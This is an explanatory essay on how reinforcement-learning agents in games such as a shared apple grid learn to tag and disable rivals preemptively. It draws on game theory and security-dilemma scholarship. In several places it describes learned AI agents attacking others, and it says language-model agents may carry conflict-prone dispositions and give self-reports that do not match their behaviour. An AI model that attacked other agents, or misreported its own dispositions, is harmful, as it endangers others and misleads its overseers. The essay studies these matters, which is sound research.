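# When learning agents discover preemptive aggression in competitive environments

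## What does it mean for a learning agent to attack first?

An attack is preemptive if the attacker strikes because it expects to be attacked soon and would do worse by waiting. Strategists have long studied such attacks between states. More recently, computer scientists have seen a possible counterpart among software agents that learn by trial and error in a shared world. These agents sometimes learn to disable one another, although nobody rewards them for it.

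The best-known case is a simple game in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Two agents share a small grid where apples grow, and each apple earns one point for the agent that collects it. An agent can also tag its rival by hitting it twice with a beam, which removes the rival from the game for a fixed number of steps. Agents trained with few apples often fired at each other, even though tagging earns no points.

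The words "fear", "greed" and "revenge" can each have an exact meaning when applied to a learning agent that attacks first, but only in terms of how the agent learns.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning produces behaviour that no programmer has written down. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the learning process as a loop. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes, to increase future reward. The loop runs through many episodes, each one complete play of the game.

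In the apple game, an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The agent sees a coloured image of the squares up to 15 ahead of it and 10 to each side. It has eight actions: moving in four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still. Its policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, which is tiny by current standards.

The quantity that the agent learns to maximise is the discounted return, a sum of all later rewards in which distant ones count for less:

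G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with γ at 0 considers only the immediate reward, and that it becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. Leibo and colleagues use a default of 0.99, which makes an apple 50 steps away worth about 60% of an apple now. At 0.9, it would be worth about 0.5%. The discount factor matters for aggression because firing a beam brings no immediate reward. Any benefit comes later, as apples that the absent rival does not take, so an agent with γ at 0 could never learn that firing is worthwhile.

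To choose actions, each agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it will get if it takes action a in situation s. Every remembered step of experience corrects the estimate a little:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new situation s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never discover actions it had underrated, so training includes exploration, in which the agent sometimes ignores its estimates and acts at random. The first shots in any training run are therefore random actions. Leibo and colleagues lowered the probability of acting at random from 1.0 to 0.1 as training went on.

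Learning by trial and error works best when the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation keeps having the same consequences on average. A rival that is also learning breaks this condition. Walking past a rival that hasn't yet learned to aim is safe, but doing so may become dangerous millions of steps later. The agents in the apple game have no special mechanism for handling this. Each treats the other as a changing part of the environment, without reasoning about what the other is learning.

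In the definition of a preemptive attack, "expects" therefore means only that the agent's estimate for waiting is low because waiting in similar positions tended to end with the agent being hit. The agent has no theory of its rival's plans.

### Greed and fear

The incentives are easiest to see in a game with a single decision. Two agents each choose to hold back or to attack, and four payoffs describe the result for either one. It receives R when both hold back, T when it alone attacks, S when its rival alone attacks, and P when both attack. (The letters stand for reward, temptation, sucker and punishment.) Leibo and colleagues, following earlier work on cooperation, count the game as a social dilemma when the payoffs meet four conditions:

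1. R > P: mutual restraint beats mutual attack.
2. R > S: mutual restraint beats suffering a one-sided attack.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual restraint beats an even chance of being the lone attacker or the lone victim.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The first three conditions make peace worthwhile, and the fourth gives an agent a reason to attack anyway. Greed is the difference T − R, the gain from attacking a rival that holds back. Fear is P − S, the loss an agent avoids by attacking when its rival attacks too. Here and below, both words refer only to these differences. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) likewise state explicitly in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* that they do not mean any cognitive or emotional process by the terms.

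Three classic games combine greed and fear in different ways. The numbers come from Leibo and colleagues, and each table gives the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

Prisoner's Dilemma (greed 1, fear 1):

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Stag Hunt (greed −1, fear 1):

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
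| Attack | 3 | 1 |

Chicken (greed 1, fear −1):

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Attack | 4 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent does better by attacking, whatever its rival does. But if both attack, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if neither did. In the Stag Hunt, an agent gains nothing by attacking a peaceful rival, so its only reason to attack is that the rival might. In Chicken, an agent gains by attacking a peaceful rival, but the worst outcome is when both attack.

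A little algebra makes the contrast sharper. If the rival attacks with probability p, the expected gain from attacking over holding back is

(1 − p)(T − R) + p(P − S).

Greed is weighted by the chance that the rival is peaceful, and fear by the chance that it is not. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the gain from attacking is 1 at every value of p. For the Stag Hunt it is 2p − 1, so attacking pays only if the rival is more likely than not to attack. For Chicken it is 1 − 2p, so attacking pays only if the rival will probably hold back. A sign that the rival is about to attack is thus a reason to attack in a Stag Hunt and a reason to hold back in Chicken. Preemptive attack is therefore easiest to isolate in games with payoffs like those of the Stag Hunt.

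Some games have neither greed nor fear. Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, call them harmony games, and an agent in one has no incentive to abandon peace. They also divide greed and fear by the range between the highest and lowest payoff, which puts games with different scoring on one scale from −1 to 1. (The values in the tables above all become 1/4 or −1/4.) Some researchers combine the two incentives into a single measure of how severe a dilemma is, but Kitts and colleagues give a good reason to keep them separate. In their simulated networks of agents that copy their most successful neighbour, greed and fear had quite different effects on how much cooperation survived, although no agent was built to respond to them differently. Research on learning agents still uses the distinction. For example, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the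 greed and fear conditions for each agent separately, since agents in the same game may have unequal payoffs.

Leibo and colleagues classify whole policies rather than single actions, because no single move in a gridworld shows that an agent is aggressive, and a shot may hit nobody. They measure how often a policy fires while both agents are in play, and count policies with a low rate as cooperative and those with a high rate as defecting. They then play the policies against each other and average the scores over full episodes to estimate R, T, S and P. A game of many steps is a sequential social dilemma if these averages meet the four conditions.

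Fear, measured over an episode, is the benefit of being aggressive towards an aggressive rival. An agent could get this benefit even if it always lost the first exchange. In the apple game, P exceeds S because two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time. The first-strike advantage, which is how much better an agent does by striking first than by being struck first, therefore has to be measured separately.

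### Four reasons for one shot

Payoffs describe the incentive to attack, but the study of war has a more developed vocabulary for what a particular attack responds to. *Striking First*, a 2006 study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, distinguishes preemptive from preventive attacks. A preemptive attacker believes that the enemy is about to attack and that striking first will be better than letting it do so. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A preventive attacker faces a less immediate threat. It usually expects the balance of strength to shift against it and wants to fight "sooner rather than later", as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. Both are offensive acts with a defensive purpose, and the study treats them as two ends of a continuum.

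Attacks can also be predatory or retaliatory. A predatory attack is made for gain and would benefit the attacker even if the target were harmless. A retaliatory attack is a response to an earlier attack. Small variations on the apple game can illustrate all four kinds.

| Kind of attack | Example | The agent would hold fire if |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | The rival has turned and needs one more step to line up its beam. The agent fires before it can. | the rival had no beam |
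| Preventive | Every twentieth apple lengthens an agent's beam. The rival has eighteen and poses no danger yet. The agent tags it now. | the rival's beam could not grow |
| Predatory | The rival has its back turned and its beam does not work. The agent tags it and takes the whole patch. | apples were so plentiful that a rival made no difference |
| Retaliatory | The rival tagged the agent earlier. The agent returns to the map and tags the rival. | the rival had left it alone |

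A recording of the map would look the same in all four cases: one agent lines up its beam, hits another agent twice, and that agent vanishes. The same problem arises with states. *Striking First* classes the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preventive, but notes that it would have looked essentially the same if Saddam Hussein had been behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which case it would have been a counteroffensive.

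Inspecting the agent's network does not quickly reveal its motive either, because the network assigns each action a single estimated return that combines the apples the agent will gain with the hits it will avoid. In the apple game, a successful shot nearly always removes both a competitor and a source of danger. Most of the social dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in this game were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which greed and fear both favor defection. Separating the motives requires experiments that change one consideration and hold the rest fixed.

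An agent's design can at least rule out some interpretations of its behavior. The policies in the apple game take only the current view as input and have no memory, so they cannot make a shot depend on an earlier hit unless that hit left a visible trace. Two of these agents taking turns tagging each other therefore cannot be retaliating in the strict sense, even though it looks very much like revenge.

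### Dispositions, learned and imported

If single shots are ambiguous, we can ask about the agent's disposition instead. For a trained network, this should mean a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, with no claim about feelings or intentions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word in much this way while warning against anthropomorphism. It keeps the term because such traits can be largely independent of an agent's assigned goal and still affect how the agent pursues it. For example, two agents may both have the goal of collecting apples, but only one may shoot on sight.

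A disposition also differs from a capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, and measures several in language models, including risk aversion. The researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and estimated how far each had moved. These estimates predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and including capability as well improved the predictions further. In the apple game, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so an agent that never attacks may have no tendency to attack or may not have learned to aim.

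The hardest part of the definition to meet is "across situations". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 language models a personality questionnaire that mixes items such as "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool". A respondent with a real trait should answer these in opposite directions, but many models leaned towards one end of the scale whatever the item. This bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. A high rate of beam fire could mislead in a similar way if the agent fires just as often when no rival is near. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that more than one disposition can fit the outputs seen in a sample of conditions. Testing under more varied conditions narrows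 the possibilities, especially those conditions where competing explanations predict different behaviour.

The source of a disposition depends on the kind of agent. The agents in the apple game start with arbitrary behaviour and learn only inside the game. If they become aggressive, the cause lies somewhere in the rewards, the map, the rival and the learning algorithm, and an experimenter can vary each of these and train again. A language-model agent is a large language model that chooses actions from text descriptions of its environment. It has already been trained on human writing, including military history and game theory, and then on human feedback. It may attack on its first move, before the environment has rewarded it for anything.

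*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes two sources of conflict-prone dispositions. Competitive training can select for aggression, for instance when developers keep the agents that outperform others. Agents can also pick up human tendencies from human data, such as vengefulness or the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

Language-model agents are also very sensitive to their prompts. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five personas set by a written instruction and scored the 25 combinations on their values. The persona explained 79 per cent of the variance in the scores and the underlying model 21 per cent, which suggests that models have some tendencies that persist across prompts. But when a language model strikes first in an experiment, the wording of the scenario may be the main cause. Asking the model why it attacked is not a reliable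 way to check. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) warns that models' self-reported dispositions may not match their behaviour, and gives low impulsivity as a trait that frequently appears in these self-reports.

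## Why might two agents that both prefer peace attack each other?

Two agents can both prefer peace to every other outcome and still fight, because each must act before it knows what the other will do. In the Stag Hunt, a game named after an illustration by Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts trap a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects someone to leave does better to leave too. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, lists some innocent reasons for suspicion. Another hunter may misunderstand the situation, chase a rabbit on impulse, or doubt that a third hunter will stay. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse because it gives the others a reason to expect the speaker to leave.

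Jervis, a political scientist, used the hunt to explain conflict between states and added a problem that the hunters don't have. In this problem, called the security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone, but Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain saw an offensive weapon. The British often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to British ships.

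The dilemma is worse when governments don't realise they are in it. A government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that everyone else knows this. If a neighbour objects, or arms in reply, the government concludes that the neighbour must be planning aggression, and it arms further. In 1949, for example, the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that no nation need fear the NATO treaty unless it was contemplating an attack.

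A tagging beam creates the same difficulty on a small scale. An agent that turns to aim at an approaching rival makes itself safer but puts the rival in the line of fire.

### How much suspicion is enough

Suppose that an agent does better under mutual restraint than by attacking a peaceful rival, so R exceeds T. Suppose also that it would rather fight than be a lone victim, so P exceeds S. If it believes that its rival will attack with probability p, its expected gain from attacking is, as before, (1 − p)(T − R) + p(P − S). That gain is positive when

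p > p* = (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The threshold p* balances the losses from two possible mistakes. An agent loses R − T if it attacks a rival that would have held back, and P − S, defined earlier as fear, if it holds back against a rival that attacks.

| Case | R | T | P | S | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Being struck first hurts less | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
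| Attacking a peaceful rival pays almost as well as peace | 10 | 9.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Attacking a peaceful rival pays better than peace | 10 | 12 | 4 | 0 | none |

In the starting case, an agent that puts the chance of being attacked at 0.4 expects 6.0 from holding back and 5.8 from attacking. At 0.5, it expects 5.0 from holding back and 5.5 from attacking, so attacking becomes the better choice. Raising S from 0 to 3 lifts the threshold for attacking to 0.75, even though the payoffs from attacking don't change. In the third case, the agent still prefers peace, but an estimated 11% chance of being attacked is enough to make it attack.

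The last case has no threshold because attacking is better than holding back at every value of p. T exceeds R, so the agent gains 2 by attacking a rival that is certain to hold back, and it gains 4 by attacking one that is certain to attack. The agent therefore has a reason to attack even if it does not fear being attacked.

Jervis identified the same influences without the formula. Agents are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from mutual restraint, gain less from exploiting others, lose more from mutual conflict and lose less from being exploited. Jervis gives the most weight to the loss from being exploited. A hunter who will starve without food today is likely to take the rabbit, even one who prefers venison and trusts the others. States are usually harder to kill than people, and a state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what others do.

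### Fear of being feared

The chance p depends partly on what an agent thinks its rival believes. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this could multiply a small initial fear into a large one. Schelling (1980) introduces the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to, and so on, with each layer of suspicion seeming to add to the danger.

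Schelling analysed a game in which each player gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, 0 if both attack, and −0.5 if only the other attacks. With these payoffs, a player does better by attacking only if the other is more than 50% likely to attack. Each player also has some fixed chance of attacking when it should not, perhaps through irrationality or an accident, and both players know both chances.

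Fear of surprise attack either leads both players to attack or adds no danger. If each player's chance of a mistaken attack is 0.2, deciding to hold back is worth 0.64 and deciding to attack is worth 0.40, so both hold back. If each chance is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.10, so both attack. Further layers of suspicion don't change either result. Below the threshold at which attacking becomes the better choice, neither player has a reason to attack, and each can work out that the other has none. Above it, the basic chance of a mistake is already reason enough. If only one player's chance is above the threshold, its rival attacks in self-defence, and the first player foresees this and attacks too.

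This reassuring half of the result depends on calm calculation. If fear instead makes the householder more likely to shoot, the burglar has more to fear and becomes more likely to shoot too, which frightens the householder further.

Schelling also found that imperfect warning systems could produce such a spiral between rational players. A system that misses fewer real attacks usually raises more false alarms. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely will tend to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to "retaliate" against an attack that never happened. That gives the other side a reason to act on weaker evidence too. Both would be better off if they could agree to require stronger evidence, but each would find it hard to check that the other was doing so. Learning agents may be closer to this model than to the calculating players, since many change their behaviour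 gradually in response to what happens to them.

### When a few agents may be hostile

In Schelling's basic game, each player knows exactly how dangerous the other is. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) drops that assumption in a model that draws on the two economists' 2004 work. Each agent has some level of reluctance to attack, for whatever reason, and its rival can't observe that level. A few agents have so little reluctance that they would attack even a peaceful rival. The rest are security-seekers, who attack only if they think the rival is likely enough to attack them.

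A numerical example shows how a few agents can drive many others to attack. Two agents share a prize worth 1 equally while they are at peace. If one attacks alone, it wins the whole prize with probability 0.9. If both attack, each wins with probability 0.5. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.3. Before subtracting its private cost, an agent therefore expects 0.6 from attacking a peaceful rival and 0.5 from peace. If its rival attacks, it expects 0.2 from attacking too and −0.2 from not attacking.

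Suppose agents' private costs of attacking are spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.39. Only agents with a cost below 0.1, about 6% of the total, would attack a peaceful rival. But each agent knows that it has a 6% chance of meeting one of these, and that risk leads agents with a cost just above 0.1 to attack as well, which raises the share of attackers to 13%. The higher risk then raises the share to 19%, and so on until every agent attacks. War is certain in the model's only equilibrium, although 94% of the agents are security-seekers. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap.

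The cascade continues only if each group of agents is just slightly more reluctant than the one before and every agent would attack under some circumstances. If costs range from 0.08 to 0.60 instead, some agents would hold back even if they were certain to be attacked, and the cascade stops when about 9% attack. The presence of a few hostile agents therefore doesn't necessarily lead the whole population to fight.

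Peace is also more likely when agents can visibly give up the option of attacking. In an extension of the model based on Andrew Kydd's 1997 work, agents first choose whether to mobilise, and only those that do can attack. An agent that stays unarmed is helpless against a hostile rival, but it gives a security-seeker no reason to attack. With the original range of costs, about 11% of agents mobilise in equilibrium, and about 87% of encounters end in peace. The spiral still occurs when two security-seekers both mobilise, because each takes the other's preparations as a sign that it may be hostile, and they fight.

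### Offence, defence and four worlds

The payoffs in these games depend partly on the offence-defence balance. Jervis says that offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and that defence has the advantage when the reverse is true.

This definition covers two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack, which mainly affects arms races. The second is whether, given the forces both sides already have, a state does better to strike first or to absorb a blow. This mainly affects whether a crisis turns into a war, and it bears directly on the threshold p*. When R = 10, T = 7, P = 4 and S = 3, p* is 0.75. If a new weapon adds 2 to a lone attacker's payoff and takes 2 from its victim's, p* falls to 0.25.

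Jervis's second variable is whether others can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. A fort can stop an invader but cannot occupy anyone else's land. Heavy mobile guns are especially useful for breaking through fortifications. Many weapons serve both purposes, and diplomats working on disarmament between the world wars spent much of their time arguing over which weapons counted as offensive. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

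| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors, arms races are likely, and crises turn into wars. | A milder security dilemma. Peaceful states can often make themselves safe without endangering others much. |
| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. States that arm for attack give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

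When defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures look alike, one side's new arms still worry the other. But the other side can restore its safety with a smaller addition, so each reaction is smaller than the last and the arms race levels off. Jervis thinks most periods of history come closest to this case.

When offence has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures are visibly different, a peaceful state can remove much of the doubt about its intentions by buying only defensive weapons. If defending is too expensive, though, even that state may strike first to avoid being struck.

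Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, mainly because its leaders believed that offence had the advantage. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already had, Europe would have been doubly stable. An agent acts on the payoffs it expects, which may differ from the ones it would actually get.

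A game with a single beam belongs in the top row because agents use the same beam to attack and to defend. The column depends on details such as how many hits it takes to remove a rival, and the balance between attack and defence is hard to measure even in a game.

### Bargains that nobody can enforce

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon objected to explaining wars as Stag Hunts. Two agents that both want peace could talk and agree to hold back, so it seems far-fetched that two states would fail to do so if coordination were their only problem.

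The objection is reasonable when agents can communicate and know each other's payoffs, but agents in the apple game have no action for sending messages. An agent that may be facing a hostile rival also has less reason to trust the rival's assurances. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that talk can help, but that in general only a binding treaty removes the Hobbesian trap.

In Fearon's own account of preemptive war, two sides can fight without any misunderstanding. In his example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. This is a commitment problem, meaning that both sides prefer some deal to fighting, but at least one of them would gain by breaking it. Repeating the game does not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate in the next round.

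The same problem can defeat any division of a prize. Let the prize be worth 1, and let each side win with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.3 if it is struck first. War costs each side 0.1. A first strike is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so each side will keep the peace only for a share of at least 0.6, and no division can give both sides that much. If they attack at the same moment, each expects 0.4, which is worse than an even split. In general, no division can hold if

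(chance of winning when striking first) − (chance of winning when struck first) > (the two sides' costs of war added together).

In the terms used here, an even split makes R 0.5 and T 0.6, so Fearon's extreme case is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which attacking is better even for a side that does not fear being attacked. If war instead reduces each side's payoff by 0.25, T falls to 0.45 and the even split can hold. But P is then 0.25 and S is 0.05, so p* is only 0.2. Fearon doubts that the extreme case has caused many real wars. A large first-strike advantage more plausibly makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer divisions that both sides would respect.

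The result also depends on what "offensive advantage" means. If attacking improves a side's chance of winning, it creates the commitment problem. If attacking only reduces a side's losses from fighting, the range of workable bargains narrows, but the commitment problem does not arise. If attacking makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, sides that care mainly about survival may become less willing to fight.

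Preventive war has a similar structure, but the danger lies further in the future. Suppose that a prize yields 1 in every period and that each side values a payoff one period away at 0.9 of the same payoff now, so holding the prize forever is worth 10. A rising side would win a war with probability 0.3 today and 0.6 from the next period onwards. War would reduce the declining side's payoff by 2. If the declining side fights today, it expects (0.7 × 10) − 2 = 5. If it waits, the rising side will be able to demand 0.8 of the prize from the next period on. Even if the rising side gives up the whole prize today, waiting is worth only 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. The rising side would promise to demand less later, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. The declining side in this model fights to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects an attack. The rising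 side can sometimes avoid the war by visibly limiting the source of its new strength.

Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive war, preemptive attack and disputes over anything that affects future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich Crisis. In each case, an agent that keeps the peace may later face a stronger rival, and the rival cannot credibly promise not to use that strength.

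### What retaliation changes

The ability to retaliate can deter an attack even when no defence is possible. If a victim can strike back with probability r and cause a loss of L, the payoff from attacking a peaceful rival falls from T to T − rL. In the starting case, where the threshold p* is 0.43, a 50% chance of retaliation with L = 6 raises p* to 0.60, and certain retaliation raises it to 0.69. Retaliation can also deter attacks motivated by greed. If T is 12 and the victim cannot retaliate, attacking is always the better choice. With the same L, a 50% chance of retaliation lowers the payoff from attacking to 9, below the 10 that peace brings, and p* becomes 0.2. Certain retaliation raises p* to 0.5.

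Forces that survive a first strike can also make waiting less dangerous. If being struck first becomes no worse than fighting from the start, S rises to equal P, fear disappears and p* reaches 1. The agent can then wait for clear evidence of an attack.

Schelling distinguishes situations in which either side can destroy the other from those in which both can do so no matter who strikes first, though the two can look equally balanced. Two men with pistols in the Old West were in the first situation, which is unstable, because whoever shot first lived. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with good aim, neither would gain by shooting first. A force's value depends on how much of it would survive the first strike, so 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of survival. Schelling suggests that a side may benefit from visibly reducing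 its own ability to surprise its rival, or from paying for the rival's warning system.

Weapons in general do not have such a reliable effect. Chassang and Padró i Miquel, in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010), found that weapons can deter or destabilise when each side is uncertain what the other will do. According to Baliga and Sjöström's summary, their analysis includes a risk-dominance condition under which peace cannot last. In a single symmetric Stag Hunt-type game, attack is risk-dominant if it is the better choice against a rival that is equally likely to attack or hold back, or equivalently if p* is below one half.

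More weapons could raise or lower the threshold, as a simple example shows. R stays at 10, and every payoff from war gets worse as weapons accumulate.

| Weapons on each side | T | P | S | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0.67 |
| More | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Many | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.78 |

If each side were sure that the other would hold back, only the comparison between R and T would matter, and every new weapon would make peace safer. Under uncertainty, each side must also consider how much it would lose if attacked by surprise. The first increase makes attack risk-dominant because it mainly hurts the victim of a surprise attack. The second mainly hurts the attacker, so peace becomes more secure than it was at the start.

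A disaster that harms everyone may not deter aggression the way retaliation does. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks), where a catastrophe hurts both the leader and the follower. If the rival is going to press ahead anyway, an agent bears the shared loss whether it moves or waits, so the loss does not affect its decision.

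The four payoffs show where this argument applies. Subtracting the same loss from T, P and S leaves P − S unchanged, so an agent that is certain its rival will attack still attacks, however large the loss. But the loss also widens the gap between R and T, which raises p*. A shared disaster can therefore still deter agents that see a real chance of mutual restraint. Tan assumes that the agents in the race no longer see that chance.

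### Agents that nobody has seen

All these models assume that the agents know who is in the game. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines what happens when they do not. It starts from the Dark Forest argument, best known from Liu Cixin's novel, that a civilisation should immediately strike any other it detects. But others that the attacker has not noticed may see the strike.

In Dam's model, an agent wants only to survive for as long as possible. It has located one neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent survives a step without attacks with probability 0.9. An attack by the neighbour destroys it with probability 0.99, and its own strike destroys the neighbour with probability 0.9. If the neighbour is certain to attack at every step after the first, then over three steps the agent can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes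 in the first, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing.

That comparison leaves out any unseen agents. In the worst case, they punish a strike and protect an agent that holds back, which could favour holding back by nearly 0.9 steps. If w is the probability that an unseen agent acts, striking is sure to remain the better choice only while (1 − w) × 0.72 is at least w × 0.9, which means while w is no more than about 0.445. The general threshold is

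m / (m + a(n − 1)),

where m is the advantage of the favoured course when no unseen agent acts, a is the chance of surviving a step without attacks and n is the number of later steps. Like p*, it weighs the benefit of being right against the cost of being wrong. It is below one half for every course, and for striking it falls as the future gets longer. In the example, it is 0.398 over six later steps and 0.039 over two hundred.

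The result shows that, above the threshold, some beliefs about the unseen agents would favour a course other than striking, but not that striking is a mistake. An argument for either striking or restraint is therefore incomplete if it leaves those agents out. Unseen agents can even make a strike safer. In one of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak attacker, whose early attack leads a much stronger one to look for a target elsewhere.

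The threshold also rests on demanding assumptions: there are at least two later steps, an unseen agent may be close enough to respond by the next step, and that agent may help as well as harm. If no response can arrive before the fifth of six later steps, the threshold in the example rises from 0.398 to 0.768. If the agent knows its neighbour completely and can rule out help from strangers, the threshold for collaborating can come close to one, but the threshold for striking stays below one half. The result does not apply to an agent that knows all but one of its possible actions would destroy it.

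The objection does not apply to the apple game, which has exactly two agents. It matters more on an open computer network, where an agent cannot be sure that it knows about all the others.

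## How can trial-and-error learning lead agents to attack?

Schelling's players know every payoff and can reason about what the other side expects, but an agent that learns by trial and error has only estimates of what each action has earned so far. Its "fear" can therefore only be an average of payoffs from past encounters, many of which may have been with a rival acting at random.

### Learning from a random partner

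Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, and each time choose to wait or to attack. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier starting case (R = 10, T = 7, P = 4 and S = 0). At the start of training, each agent attacks at random in half of its encounters. Waiting earns 10 or 0, for an average of 5, while attacking earns 7 or 4, for an average of 5.5. The agents' estimates of each action's value therefore tend to favour attack, although both agents would do best if neither attacked.

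This small difference then grows. As exploration declines, each agent attacks more often, which makes waiting worse for the other. The table shows the reward for each action against a rival that attacks whenever it is not exploring.

| Rival's moves that are random | Rival attacks | Waiting earns | Attacking earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 75% | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.5 | 4.15 |

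The reward for attacking falls as the rival becomes more hostile, but the reward for waiting falls much faster. The agents end up with about 4 each instead of 10.

If a lone victim gets 3 instead of 0, waiting against a random partner earns 6.5, and attacking still earns 5.5. The agents now tend to learn to wait, even though the payoffs from attacking haven't changed.

Two training runs with identical settings can also end differently by chance, because the reward for waiting varies between 0 and 10. With S back at 0, an agent that averaged its rewards from 25 tries of each action against a random partner would still rank waiting first about 30% of the time, compared with about 3% after 400 tries of each.

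Once both agents have learned to wait, a little exploration does not make attacking the better choice. A peaceful partner that explores in 10% of its moves attacks in half of those, or 5% of all moves. Against this partner, waiting earns 9.5 and attacking earns 6.85. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived the general condition for an outcome to be stable among Q-learners, the agents described earlier that keep a running estimate for each action. Each agent's preferred action must remain the better reply to a partner that sometimes explores. In the example, peace meets this condition until exploration exceeds about 86%, when the partner's random attacks raise p above the threshold p* of 0.43. Mutual attack meets it at any rate of exploration, because an agent that prefers attack still attacks in at least half of its moves, which is above p*.

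Training often begins with fully random behaviour, as it did in the apple game. Peace is then unstable at first, and by the time it becomes stable, the agents may already have learned to attack.

### Basins of attraction and risk dominance

An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning reaches it. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) illustrates this with agents that start with a belief about their partner, choose the better action given that belief, and update the belief after each encounter. If both initially put the chance of an attack below p*, both wait, and each becomes more confident as it sees the other wait. If both start above p*, both attack and become more suspicious. If they start on opposite sides of p*, the result depends on whose belief crosses it first.

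If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 18% of pairs in the example are sure to reach peace, 33% are sure to reach mutual attack, and 49% start divided. With S at 3, the shares are 56%, 6% and 38%. Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents in versions of the Stag Hunt that differed only in the payoff for hunting alone, which corresponds to S. This payoff affected how often the pairs learned to hunt together.

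Many researchers train an agent against a copy of itself, a method called self-play. This removes the divided cases, since both copies have the same estimates. In the example, 43% of the starting points would then lead to peace and 57% to mutual attack.

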